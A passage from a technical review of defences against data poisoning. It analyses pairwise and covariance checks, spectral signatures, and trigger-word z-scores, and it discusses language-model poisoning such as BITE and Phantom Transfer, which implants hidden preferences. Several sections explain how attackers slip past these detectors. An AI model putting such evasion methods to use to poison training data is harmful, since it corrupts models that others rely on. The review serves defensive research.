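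Another experiment changed the association between gender and glasses in CelebA while keeping the marginals fixed. It used three sets of 10,000 photographs, each with the same numbers of men, women and people with glasses. Only men wore glasses in sets A and B, and only women did in set C.

| Divergence from set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|
| Average over single attributes | 1.52 | 1.51 |
| Average over all pairs | 6.14 | 9.60 |
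| Men and eyeglasses | 5.68 | 251.34 |

The single-attribute measure did not respond to the change, but the pairwise measure did, and it identified the right pair. That pair accounts for less than two fifths of the rise in the average over all 190 pairs. The rest comes from other pairs, presumably because selecting women with glasses instead of men also changed how their other attributes occurred together. An attacker who replaces whole photographs risks this kind of side effect.

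This experiment is an easy case because it reversed an association completely and had a clean set for comparison. The scores also depend on which attributes the researcher lists. *RA-ClipScore* (Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the list contains only two attributes, the original method gives every picture opposite scores for them, so it would report a perfect negative correlation whatever the pictures showed. The paper's method avoids this by scoring each attribute separately, comparing a description that includes it with one that excludes it.

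Mohus and colleagues also call their attack imperceptible to human inspection, based on sample pictures from clean and poisoned generators. But looking for visible flaws in pictures is different from looking for an association across a whole set. Kim and colleagues asked 40 people to compare sets of CelebA photographs in which being male and smiling had a correlation of 1, 0 or −1. Given a reference set, participants ranked the sets correctly about 94% of the time. The survey suggests that people can notice a strong association if they know which attributes to look at, though associations as weak as those in the poisoned generators would be harder to see.

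### The reply about clean models

Mohus and colleagues acknowledge that some of their stealth measures differ significantly, but argue that a real defender would have no clean models for comparison, so a difference would have to be large enough to arouse suspicion by itself. This is reasonable for FID, because a victim who trains one generator and gets a slightly unusual score cannot tell whether the cause is poison, the random seed or the dataset.

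But the reply also weakens their evidence for stealth. Finding no significant change in the marginals between clean and poisoned models matters little if defenders never compare the two. A defender is more likely to have the training data itself, and perhaps pair frequencies from an earlier version or a trusted sample. Comparing the data against those frequencies requires no clean generator, but the experiments did not include this check.

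## Detectors that test dependence and the clean reference they need

Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye at Purdue University had already tried several checks of how features occur together, against an attack very similar to associative poisoning. Their paper, *Feature Shift Detection* (2021), studied networks of sensors in which an attacker can change the readings of some sensors. A careful attacker might replay a sensor's readings from the previous day. Those readings would be plausible and span the sensor's usual range of values, but they would no longer fit the readings of neighbouring sensors.

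Kulinski and colleagues simulated this by shuffling one sensor's column in the data, which preserves that sensor's marginal distribution but breaks all its associations with the other sensors. Their attacker is weaker than the one Mohus and colleagues assume, because someone who sees only a few sensors can't choose which associations to break.

### Testing each feature given the others

Kulinski and colleagues test each feature's conditional distribution, which describes how the feature varies when all the other features have given values. Write p for the distribution of the clean reference, q for that of the suspect data, xⱼ for feature j, and x₋ⱼ for all the other features. The null hypothesis is that

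q(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) = p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ)

for every combination of the other features' values. With 25 sensors this takes 25 tests, whereas checking every pair takes 300. A conditional distribution also reflects associations of every order, so a perfect version of the test would detect even a parity pattern.

Estimating the conditional distributions is the hard part, and the team tried three methods. The simplest takes a record, finds the records in each dataset whose other features have similar values, and compares the two groups' values of the tested feature using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With many features, even the nearest records may be far away. Another method avoids this problem by fitting a multivariate normal distribution to each dataset, drawing 1,000 values from each conditional distribution, and comparing those with the KS statistic.

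The method they recommend also fits a distribution to each dataset, but it compares scores. The score of feature j is the slope of the log density as xⱼ changes and the other features stay fixed. Since

log p(x) = log p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) + log p(x₋ⱼ)

and the last term doesn't depend on xⱼ, the joint and the conditional density have the same slope. One calculation of the joint density's gradient therefore gives the scores of all the features at once. The test statistic for each feature is the average squared difference between its scores under the two fitted distributions.

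For two sensors with standard normal readings and a correlation of ρ, the score of the first sensor in clean data is −(x₁ − ρx₂)/(1 − ρ²). After the shuffle, it is −x₁. The squared difference, averaged over the clean records, is ρ²/(1 − ρ²), or 0.33 for a correlation of 0.5, even though the shuffle changes neither marginal.

The second sensor gives the same number, so with only two sensors the test can show that their association has changed, but not which one the attacker tampered with. In a larger network, the shuffled sensor usually stands out because it has lost its links with all its neighbours, while each neighbour has lost only one.

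A normal distribution is fully determined by its means, variances and correlations, so with this model the test is in effect a second-order check and would miss a parity pattern. With a more flexible density model, the test could detect one, given enough records to fit the model.

### Dependence tests against marginal tests

The main experiment used 25 simulated sensors, linked in four patterns. Kulinski and colleagues varied how much the other 24 sensors revealed about one in the middle of the network, measured as mutual information (MI). For normally distributed variables, MI = −½ ln(1 − R²), where R is the correlation between the sensor and its best prediction from the others. The table gives each test's recall, here the share of attacks it both detected and traced to the right sensor.

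| MI | R | Scores | Normal distribution, KS | Similar records, KS | Marginals, KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

The shuffle does not change the marginals, so the marginal tests could find the right sensor only by luck. They were also slower: a set of marginal tests took 0.200 seconds, while a score-based test took 0.044 seconds. This is further evidence against the claim that dependence is too slow to check.

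In Kulinski and colleagues' figures, the score-based test had the best recall at every level of MI except 0.01, although they write that it was best at every level. At 0.01, the test that compares similar records found almost three times as many attacks, but more than half of its alarms were wrong, either because there was no attack or because it named the wrong sensor.

Recall falls as MI falls because a shuffle can only remove an association that already exists. The missed attacks are therefore those that change the data least. An attacker who creates a strong association between two independent features makes a large change, which should be much easier to detect.

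Finding the tampered sensors is harder when there are several. An attacker who controls three can shuffle their readings together, which preserves the associations among the three and breaks only those with the other sensors. Even when the researchers set the score-based test to look for exactly three, between 26% and 56% of the sensors it flagged had not been tampered with. An attacker who controls every sensor can keep all the associations intact, and then no test of the data alone will help.

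### Natural drift

The same tests did badly on real data. Kulinski and colleagues used household energy use, gas sensor readings, and daily Covid-19 deaths in ten US states, all of which change over time even without an attack. The table gives recall and then precision (the share of alarms that were right) for detecting that an attack had happened at all.

| Data | Usual threshold, in time order | Threshold allowing for drift, in time order | Threshold allowing for drift, shuffled in time |
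|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use | 100%, 50% | 9%, 17% | 96%, 75% |
| Gas sensors | 100%, 50% | 2%, 11% | 100%, 76% |
| Covid-19 deaths | 100%, 50% | 0%, 0% | 83%, 75% |

The usual threshold comes from pooling the two datasets and repeatedly drawing two new ones from the pool at random, which shows how large the statistic gets by chance. This threshold ignores drift, so the test raised an alarm every time, and half of the alarms were false. The other threshold comes from comparing continuous stretches of clean data, so it accounts for drift, but it was so high that the test missed nearly every attack.

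Shuffling all the records in time removes the drift but keeps the associations between features. This raised recall above 80% on all three datasets, so drift had hidden the attacks. With the data in time order, a more flexible density model raised recall to 63% for energy use, but its precision was 55%, hardly better than raising an alarm every time. For the gas sensors, it doubled both recall and precision but still found only 5% of the attacks. For the Covid-19 data, it found none.

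A defender who checks this year's training data against a reference from last year has the same problem. Kulinski and colleagues conclude that telling an attack from a harmless change is difficult, and sometimes impossible, without further assumptions.

### Later work on shifted features

Later research has mostly tried to find shifted features faster and in larger tables. *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (2023) trains classifiers to distinguish the reference data from the suspect data and uses them to find the features that differ. In one simulation with 1,000 features, 200 of them corrupted, the method repeated this step until it had found all 200. It then replaces the corrupted values so that the two datasets match. A classifier that considers several features together can in principle detect a shuffled column. But the paper reports accuracy averaged over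 many kinds of manipulation, which does not show how well the method works when every marginal stays the same.

*Feature Shift Localization Network* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2025) describes what appears to be the newest successor, FSL-Net, a neural network trained on a large number of datasets. It learns to extract statistical properties of a dataset and can then find shifted features in new data without retraining. It can find a marginal-preserving attack only if those properties include joint ones. Barrabés and colleagues have accidental errors in mind, such as noisy measurements and inconsistent processing. These often change a feature's own distribution, so a tool can be good at finding them and still miss a deliberate attack that preserves the marginals.

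### Words and labels without clean data

All of these methods compare the suspect data with a reference. Where none exists, a defender can compare the data with an assumption. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* assumes that in honest data a single word reveals little about a text's label. Suppose n texts contain a word, p̂ is the share of them with a certain label, and p₀ is that label's share among all texts. The word's score is

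z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

In a dataset of N texts, this score equals the MCC of the word and the label multiplied by √(N − n). For a rare word, the score is therefore the MCC in standard errors, and the test is a second-order check that uses independence as its baseline instead of a clean reference.

Many genuine words are not independent of the label. For example, "wonderful" is more common in positive reviews. The defence still works because the planted words have far more extreme scores than the genuine ones. It flags words whose scores are about 18 standard deviations or more from the average, and removes the texts that combine such a word with the suspicious label.

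The experiments poisoned 20% of the training texts in four datasets. The attacks inserted rare words or a fixed sentence, or paraphrased texts into an unusual grammatical pattern, and gave the altered texts a target label. At this rate a trigger word is easy to detect. If half of all texts have the target label and a word appears in every poisoned text and no others, its score is √n, where n is the number of poisoned texts. In a dataset of 67,349 film reviews, the score is 116 when the attacker poisons 20% of the texts and 26 when the attacker poisons 1%.

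Using word scores alone, the defence missed at most 1.2% of the poisoned texts in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and attack, but it missed 25.9% in the paraphrasing attack on news articles. It also discarded clean texts, with the share ranging from zero in three combinations to 26.5% in the worst. Adding grammatical features reduced the share of poisoned texts missed in the news attack from 25.9% to 7.2%, but the defence then discarded 32.1% of the clean articles.

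Even that did not stop the attack. About 1,550 poisoned articles remained, and a model trained on the remaining data still gave the attacker's label 99.5% of the time. Cleaning a dataset is therefore harder than detecting tampering, for which one word with an extreme score may be enough.

Word scores also worked at lower poisoning rates, where competing methods failed. When the attacker paraphrased 1% of the texts in a question-answering dataset, the word scores missed 0.4% of them. A method based on clustering missed 99.3%, and one that requires clean samples missed 71.8%.

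All of these attacks change the marginals. Inserting a rare word makes it more common, and relabelling texts changes the label counts, so a defender with clean counts could detect both changes from the marginals alone. The z-score doesn't use either change, so it should be just as high for an attack that keeps the word and label frequencies constant, if the association between them is as strong.

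An attacker can also spread the association over many words. *BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022) does this using the same z-score. A language model generates natural-sounding word insertions and substitutions for texts that already have the target label. The attack picks the word whose score these edits can raise most, makes those edits, and moves on to the next word. In one example, the chosen words include "just", "really" and "even".

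Such edits are harder to detect when they add a common word than a rare one. Suppose half of all texts have the target label, and so do half of the 300 texts that already contain a certain word. Adding the word to 40 more texts with that label raises its score to only 2.2. A word that occurs only in those 40 texts would score 6.3. Gupta and colleagues also propose a defence that removes likely trigger words from the training data, and report that it works better against their attack than existing defences.

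### Extreme associations and genuine ones

Mohus and colleagues propose a similar defence against associative poisoning. The defender computes the MI of every pair of labelled features, flags the pairs in the extreme tails of the distribution, and makes them independent by resampling, relabelling or reversing the attack. They do not report testing it, and they say the main difficulty is that genuine associations can be stronger than planted ones.

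In a hospital where half of the patients are women and 5% of all patients are pregnant, sex and pregnancy have an MI of 0.036. If 10% of patients take a certain drug, 10% have a certain symptom, and the two are independent, then 1% have both. An attacker who doubles this overlap to 2% makes the drug look dangerous, but raises the pair's MI to only 0.005. A threshold low enough to flag the drug also flags sex and pregnancy, and every other genuine association with an MI above 0.005. Making sex and pregnancy independent in response would label half of the pregnant patients as men.

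The proposal does even worse against an attacker who weakens an association. Someone who controls a random tenth of CelebA can halve the MCC of "high cheekbones" and "male", which lowers their MI from 0.03 to about 0.007. The pair then moves away from the upper tail, towards pairs that were already nearly independent. If nobody has poisoned the data, the upper tail contains only genuine associations, so the defence would erase the strongest of them, causing the kind of damage it is meant to prevent.

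The z-score defence addresses an easier problem. A rare trigger word should not predict a label in clean data, but the attacks made it predict the label almost perfectly. Flagging the most extreme associations works when planted associations are stronger than genuine ones, but an associative poisoner can choose an extent of poisoning at which they are not.

Mohus and colleagues suggest adding a small trusted reference set or asking an expert to look at the top-ranked pairs. A ranking by MI would place the drug-symptom pair far down the list. With a reference, the defender can instead rank pairs by how much they have changed, which removes the genuine associations from the top. Without one, an expert can check every pair. A table with 40 features has 780 pairs, which would take 13 hours at one minute each. That is a lot of work, but possible for a medical dataset.

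### What makes a reference clean

A reference has to be large enough to keep sampling error low, free of the attack, and recent enough to resemble the new data.

A detector that uses pair counts can still work with some contamination in the reference. Suppose an attacker controls a share s of the suspect data and a smaller share r of the reference, and alters the association equally in both. Because the marginals are the same everywhere, the difference in MCC between the two datasets is (s − r)/s times the difference that a clean reference would show. With s at 10% and r at 1%, the defender still sees 90% of that difference.

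The difference disappears when r equals s, which happens if the defender uses a random sample of the suspect data as the reference. If the attacker has exchanged values between patients' records, staff can correct the sample against the original charts. But if the attacker has replaced some real patients with other real patients, every record in the sample will match its chart, and the sample will still contain the planted association. The image experiments of Mohus and colleagues used this second kind of attack, with a genuine photograph as each replacement. Against such attacks, a reference is clean only if the attacker had no influence over which records it contains.

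The age of the clean reference also affects detection. Suppose that changes unrelated to poisoning typically move the MCC of a pair by 0.03 from one year to the next. For a dataset the size of CelebA, this is ten times the sampling error, and the threshold for 780 pairs rises from about 0.012 to 0.12. An attacker who controls a tenth of the data, and was easy to catch with a current reference, then escapes about half the time. Collecting more records doesn't lower this threshold. Setting it properly requires several clean datasets from different times.

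Some defenders can avoid drift. A dataset's maintainers could publish its pair counts on the day of release, and users could compare their own copies with those counts, which don't become outdated because they describe the same records. The counts tolerate re-encoded and resized images, which hashes don't, but both methods protect only against tampering after release.

If the records come from many contributors, a defender can compare each contributor's pair counts with everyone else's. This needs no outside reference, but it works only if most contributors are honest and their data are normally similar.

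Mohus and colleagues call guaranteed clean datasets unrealistic, which is probably true for a web crawl. But for the fixed image collections in their experiments, a clean reference would require little more than a published table of 780 pair shares.

### A guarantee for effective attacks

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* claims that a defender can always detect an attack that works. Its Conformal Separability Test compares a model trained on clean data with one trained on the suspect data. For each model, the test takes an input and calculates, for each possible label, the share of known examples that fit the model at least as badly as the input does with that label. Labels whose share exceeds a threshold ε form the model's prediction set. If the two models' sets have no label in common, the test flags the input as poisoned.

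In the paper's example attack, a small coloured square makes a classifier label a military jet as an airliner. Suppose the clean model gives a picture with this square a value of 0.80 for "military jet" and 0.03 for "airliner", and the poisoned model gives 0.02 and 0.90. With ε at 0.05, each model's set contains one label. The labels differ, so the test flags the picture.

The guarantee follows largely from how the paper defines an effective attack. The poisoned model must accept only the attacker's label, and the clean model must reject that label at the same threshold, so the sets of labels the two models accept can't overlap. The theorem doesn't cover attacks that only make a classifier less certain, because they don't meet this definition.

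For honest data, the paper bounds the chance of a false alarm at 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75% when ε is 0.05. The proof assumes that two sequences are independent although both contain the tested record, which is impossible if that record is random. Correcting this mistake barely changes the bound. Each set omits the true label with probability at most ε, so the chance that the sets have no label in common is at most 2ε, or 10%.

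In the experiments, detection improved as the attacks became more effective. The next table shows results for CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger and ε = 0.1.

| Share of images poisoned | Attack success | Poisoned inputs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 69% | 47.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.01% | 98% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 100% | 1.2% | 1.6% |

The test also caught 91% of Witches' Brew cases, with 3% false alarms. This subtler attack makes tiny changes to some images so that the model misclassifies a different, unaltered one.

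But the defender in the patch experiments had the entire clean training set, and the suspect data were a poisoned copy of it. Comparing hashes would have found every altered image without training any model. The test would be more useful if it needed only a small clean sample from the same source, but the minimum size is unknown.

The theorem covers only changes to existing labelled records, not attacks that add records to create a spurious correlation. The paper describes such attacks as detectable but gives no guarantee, because it has no simple measure of their success. Associative poisoning replaces records rather than adding them, so this exclusion does not strictly apply to it. But associative poisoning has no trigger, and an image generator has no labels for the test to compare, so the theorem does not contradict the claim that this kind of poisoning is hard to detect.

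### Verified clean and poisoned examples

A defender who investigates a suspicious dataset may identify some poisoned records as well as some clean ones. SAGE, the method of Han and colleagues, uses both. Its standard reference for CIFAR-10 has only 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A neural network trained on a separate image collection measures how similar each remaining image is to these 22. SAGE gives more weight to the more similar reference images and removes the image being tested if the two poisons carry at least half of the total weight.

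Han and colleagues tested SAGE against three attacks that slightly alter 500 of the 50,000 training images to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. On average, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 and removed fewer than 1,000 images in total. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials, compared with 15% to 100% without a defence. SAGE did less well against four backdoor attacks, which succeeded 13% to 46% of the time, down from about 90%.

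The number of clean images SAGE wrongly removes depends heavily on which clean images the defender verifies. It wrongly removed about 200 when the defender verified the same number from every class, and between 1,500 and 2,200 when the verified images were chosen at random. Han and colleagues did not test what happens if a poisoned image gets into the clean part of the reference. They note that an attacker could make the poisons less similar to one another, though this would weaken the attack somewhat.

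SAGE relies on poisoned images sharing something that clean images lack, but the replacement photographs in associative poisoning need not share any such feature. If an investigator confirmed that an attacker had inserted two particular photographs of men with high cheekbones, the most similar pictures would include many clean photographs of such men. Removing all the similar pictures would change the association again and could leave it further from the clean value than before.

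## Images and text, where the features are not given

Counting pairs of features requires a list of features. The columns of a hospital table provide one, but for photographs or text someone has to decide which properties to count. Mohus and colleagues point out that their attacker can choose any association, including one between properties that nobody has labelled. That possibility is a better reason to doubt pairwise checks than the computing time they need.

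CelebA's 40 labelled attributes include neither background colour nor the direction a face is turned. Suppose that half of the faces point left, a fifth of the photographs have a blue background, and the two properties are independent. An attacker recolours every blue background behind a right-facing face, and gives a blue background to an equal number of left-facing photographs that didn't have one. Blue backgrounds are as common as before, but now they appear only behind left-facing faces. The poisoning extent ε is 0.1, the MCC rises from 0 to 0.5, and the attacker has edited about 24,300 of the 121,599 photographs.

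None of the 40 labels has changed, so all 40 marginals, all 780 pair shares and the full table of 2⁴⁰ combinations are the same as before. Checking larger groups of the same attributes cannot reveal this attack, so the defender has to add features.

### Labels from a classifier

One remedy is to train a classifier for each missing property and run it on every picture. As in the experiment on image generators, classifier mistakes weaken the measured association. Suppose a property has frequency p, and its classifier flags a share h of the pictures that have it and a share f of those that don't. The classifier then flags a share m = ph + (1 − p)f of all pictures, and its labels have a correlation with the truth of

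r = (h − f) √(p(1 − p) / (m(1 − m))).

If each classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the other property and to the other classifier's mistakes, the measured MCC is the true MCC multiplied by the two correlations, r₁ and r₂. This table assumes two equally common properties and classifiers that are wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the property is present.

| Frequency of each property | r | Measured MCC as a share of the true one | Records needed, compared with perfect labels |
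|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 64% | 2.4 times as many |
| 10% | 0.62 | 39% | 6.6 times as many |
| 2% | 0.35 | 12% | 67 times as many |

Labeling errors weaken the measured correlation most for rare properties, because false positives outnumber true positives. In the example with blue backgrounds, the same classifiers would give an MCC of 0.29 instead of 0.5. That is still about 100 standard errors from zero, so imperfect labels are good enough to detect a strong attack on common properties in a large dataset.

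Classifier errors can also create correlations. If both classifiers tend to give false positives on dark photographs, their labels will be correlated even when the properties are not. The same classifiers should produce the same false correlation on a clean reference dataset, so comparing the two datasets largely removes it.

The formula also shows when the original 40 attributes might reveal the attack. If the attacker replaces whole photographs instead of recolouring them, a labelled attribute that is correlated with an unlabelled property acts like a poor classifier for that property. Suppose one attribute has a correlation of 0.3 with blue backgrounds, another has a correlation of 0.3 with left-facing faces, and neither is otherwise related to the attack. The MCC between the two attributes shifts by 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.045, which is above the threshold of 0.0115 for CelebA. With correlations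 of 0.1, the shift is 0.005 and the check misses the attack.

A defender can add classifiers to measure more attributes, but the list will never be complete. Models such as CLIP can score any attribute that a defender describes in words, but somebody still has to think of it.

### Words, phrases and learned concepts

Text comes with a ready-made list of features, because every word and short phrase can be one. The word-label scores in the previous section use such a list. But many different words can express the same idea. If ten synonyms express an idea equally often and each text about it uses only one of them, each word detects the idea with no false positives but misses 90% of the texts about it. If two such ideas each appear in a tenth of the texts and have an MCC of 0.2 with each other, the MCC for each of the 100 word pairs is only about 0.018.

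Sparse autoencoders, networks that convert another model's internal activity into a long list of numbers, provide a list of concepts instead. Most of the numbers are zero, and each position in the list tends to correspond to one recognisable concept. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the list has 65,536 entries, of which 61,521 have a description. The method marks which concepts occur in each text. It can then compare how often each concept occurs in different datasets (a first-order check) or count how often each pair of concepts occurs together (a second-order check).

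To test the pairwise version, Jiang and colleagues added ten texts with a planted combination, such as Croatian with many emojis, to 990 ordinary texts. The method recovered the planted pairs. A language model given the same texts found the pairs in only some of ten reshuffled versions. This was an easy case, because the added texts also made the planted concepts more frequent, and the method used independence as its baseline. On real data, the same method found that offensive language occurs together with mentions of race, gender and religion, an association that can arise without an attacker.

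Their score, normalised pointwise mutual information, also favours rare concepts. It divides ln(P₁₁/(pq)) by −ln P₁₁. Two concepts that always occur together score 1, but the blue backgrounds and left-facing faces would score only 0.43. In one test on real text, Jiang and colleagues considered pairs that scored above 0.6. A defender looking for associative poisoning would do better to compare each pair with a clean reference, but testing so many pairs raises the threshold. With 1.9 billion pairs, the Bonferroni threshold is about 6.7 standard errors, or an MCC shift of 0.07 for 10,000 texts. Rare concepts need the stricter calculation described earlier.

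*LatentDiff* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to compare collections of images, but it tests each concept separately. It would therefore miss the recoloured backgrounds unless the autoencoder had a single entry for "left-facing face against blue".

### Means and covariances of learned representations

A defender can also use features that have no names. A neural network turns each picture or text into a list of numbers, called its representation, and each number can serve as a feature. Comparing the means of these features is a first-order check, and comparing their covariances is a second-order check, because each covariance involves two features. The 2,048 numbers that FID uses form about 2.1 million pairs.

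Suppose the representation responds separately to two properties A and B, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent:

representation = base + A·u + B·v + unrelated variation.

Here u and v are lists of numbers that show how much each property changes the representation. Associative poisoning does not change how often A or B occurs, so the mean of the representation stays the same. The table of covariances changes by

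ε(uvᵀ + vuᵀ),

where uvᵀ is the table of all products of an entry of u and an entry of v. A covariance check can therefore detect an association between properties that nobody has named. If the representation also contains a number that responds specifically to A and B together, the mean changes too, and even a first-order check can work.

If the representation ignores one of the properties, u or v is zero and the covariances do not change. Image networks often train on randomly mirrored pictures, so they learn to represent a picture and its mirror image almost alike. If a network gave left-facing and right-facing faces identical representations, no statistic of any order computed from those representations could detect the attack on blue backgrounds. Covariances also miss a parity pattern among three properties if the representation responds to each property separately.

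### Spectral signatures

The best-known defence based on covariances looks for a small group of unusual records rather than a changed association. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, describe these steps:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the representations of all records with that label and subtract their mean.
3. Find the direction in which these representations vary most, which is the top eigenvector of their covariance table.
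4. Score each record by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
5. Remove the records with the highest scores and train again.

This requires no clean reference, but the defender must assume an upper limit on the number of poisoned records. It works because a distant minority raises the variance much more than it moves the mean. If a share s of the records lies at a distance Δ from the rest, the mean moves by sΔ, but the variance in that direction grows by s(1 − s)Δ². Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if Δ² is at least 6σ²/s, where σ² is the largest variance within either group. For a share of 5%, this is a distance of about 11σ. At that distance, the mean moves by only 0.55σ, while the variance grows by 5.7σ².

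In one experiment, researchers added poisoned pictures of cars to the pictures labelled "cat". The mean moved by about 8% of its length, and the largest singular value of the covariance matrix rose by 85%. The method failed on raw pixels. A trained classifier separates poisoned from clean pictures better because the trigger helps it predict the label, so training amplifies the trigger's signal.

An attacker can avoid the separation between poisoned and clean representations. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the defence on poisoned pictures whose representations barely differed from those of clean ones. Of the 800 pictures in each test, 100 were poisoned. The defence flagged 135 pictures, but in most tests none of them were poisoned. Choosing 135 at random would have found about 17 of the poisoned pictures.

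Associative poisoning does not have to create a distant group either, because the replacement photographs are ordinary members of the dataset. In the example with blue backgrounds, if u and v have length 1 and are at right angles, the attack raises the variance along the direction halfway between them by 0.1. Lighting or pose could easily cause more variance than that in clean photographs. Subtracting the covariances of a clean reference would isolate the change, but the standard method has no such reference.

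Similar methods exist for program code and language models. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of code, where backdoors succeeded every time even with 1% of the data poisoned. *GradSentry* (2026) examines the gradient of each text, which shows how training on that text would change the model. It found every poisoned text when models were fully fine-tuned, but it relies on backdoors leaving a trace in individual gradients, and a record that is unusual only in combination with thousands of others may not leave one.

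### Phantom Transfer

In language models, the relevant features may be so subtle that nobody can name them even after the attack. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) builds on subliminal learning, in which a model acquires another model's preference by training on apparently unrelated text that the other model wrote. The attacker uses a model with a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, to write short answers to everyday requests, and then removes answers that reveal the preference. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still acquire the preference, even models from a different company. Over 32 training runs, they named the target of the preference in 51% of answers to questions about their favourites, compared with 0.25% after training on clean data.

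The attack still worked after each of 11 defences applied to the data, including a control that removed a random 10% of the texts. This table shows how each defence used the data and how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target afterwards, averaged over four targets. Without any defence, the average was 63%.

| Defence | What it examined | Target named |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | Nothing | 60% |
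| Word frequencies, general reference | Many texts together | 63% |
| Word frequencies, matching clean reference | Many texts together | 61% |
| Language-model judge, attack unknown | 1,000 texts for themes, then each text | 54% |
| Language-model judge, attack fully described | Each text alone | 50% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | Each text alone | 33% |
| Activation clustering | Many texts together | 50% |
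| Spectral signatures | Many texts together | 63% |
| SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures | Many texts together | 58% |
| Isolation forest, an outlier detector | Many texts together | 57% |
| Classifier trained on the poison itself | Each text alone | 32% |

Draganov and colleagues call their filters "dataset-level" because most of them use many texts to decide which ones to remove. Only one of the 11 defences, the judge without knowledge of the attack, assesses whether the dataset as a whole is poisoned, which it does after reading 1,000 texts. None of them uses a statistical test for this. The datasets in these tests were also entirely poisoned, which makes the results for outlier detectors less informative. Spectral signatures, for instance, are meant to find a poisoned minority among clean records. The tests also computed them using representations from a general-purpose text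 model, without the training on suspect data that Tran and colleagues found necessary to amplify the signal.

The classifier trained on the poison chose between clean text and four targets, and was right roughly 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is far too inaccurate for filtering out poisoned texts, but it could still help detect that a dataset is poisoned, because averages over many texts can be much more reliable. If the classifier assigned a particular target to 30% of the texts in a poisoned dataset and 20% in a clean one, a sample of 1,000 texts from each would show a difference of about five standard errors.

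The word-frequency filter may have picked up such a difference. With the general reference, it flagged 5.1% of the texts in the dataset promoting the United Kingdom and 3.6% in a clean dataset. For 10,000 texts in each, that gap is also about five standard errors. This does not prove poisoning, because the filter reacted to details such as code formatting, which can differ between honest datasets. Draganov and colleagues recommend "distribution-level audits", along with checks of where the data came from and audits of the trained model.

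Phantom Transfer is not designed to preserve marginals, so its success is weak evidence about pairwise checks in particular. The attack's strength depends on the poisoned share of the dataset rather than the number of poisoned texts, and 2,000 poisoned texts among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. An attacker therefore can't hide a fixed number of poisoned texts in an ever larger clean dataset without weakening the attack, which should help a defender who tests the whole dataset.

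### Testing a whole fine-tuning dataset

Several studies from 2026 examine whole datasets. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) average a model's internal activity over all the training texts. This average is a first-order statistic of a learned representation. They then add a multiple of it to the activity of the not-yet-fine-tuned model while it answers test questions, and check whether its answers change. The datasets contained hidden preferences that neither keyword searches nor a language-model judge found.

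| Hidden preference | Named before training | Predicted | Named after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the right direction for three of the four preferences, though it greatly underestimated the effect for Reagan. For New York City, it predicted a rise, but training caused a collapse. Wang and colleagues also chose the multiple that gave the best result, which a defender couldn't do without knowing the outcome. In addition, every text in the biased datasets carried the bias. Still, the results suggest that an average over a dataset can contain a signal that is invisible in single texts.

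*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) doesn't require the defender to guess the preference. Its method, SALVE, searches for the instruction that makes the original model most likely to produce the training answers. If a model wrote the answers y to requests x under a hidden instruction, then in theory no other instruction t gives a lower average loss,

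L(t) = average of −ln p(y | x, t).

Each answer may favour the true instruction only slightly, but the evidence adds up over thousands of answers. SALVE first fits a list of numbers that acts as an instruction, then has the model put it into words and keeps the sentences that lower the loss most. Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number sequences written by a model that had been told to love a certain animal. The recovered instruction named the animal in 18 of 20 runs, while prompt-search methods without the verbalising step never named it.

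The proof assumes that the same model wrote the answers and that nobody filtered them, whereas Phantom Transfer filters its answers and works across models. SALVE also worked on existing preference data, which pairs each request with a preferred and a rejected answer. The researchers selected examples that encourage flattery or harmful behaviour, as an attacker could. SALVE often recovered the trait using a different model from the one used for selection. On randomly selected data, it almost always returned generic instructions.

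A list of meaningful concepts may not be enough to detect such attacks. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. Transfer became stronger, which suggests that the signal can consist of accidental connections inside one model rather than shared meanings. Phantom Transfer's success across different models suggests a more widely shared signal, perhaps subtle wording that many models associate with the target. Draganov and colleagues have not identified that signal.

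A pairwise test can be informative when concepts do capture the change. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) also study preference data. They group the concepts found by a sparse autoencoder and measure how much more each group appears in preferred answers than in rejected ones. They then compare this difference for requests that express a certain concept with the difference for all other requests. The result is zero if the request and the preference are unrelated, so this is a second-order check that uses the rest of the dataset as its baseline.

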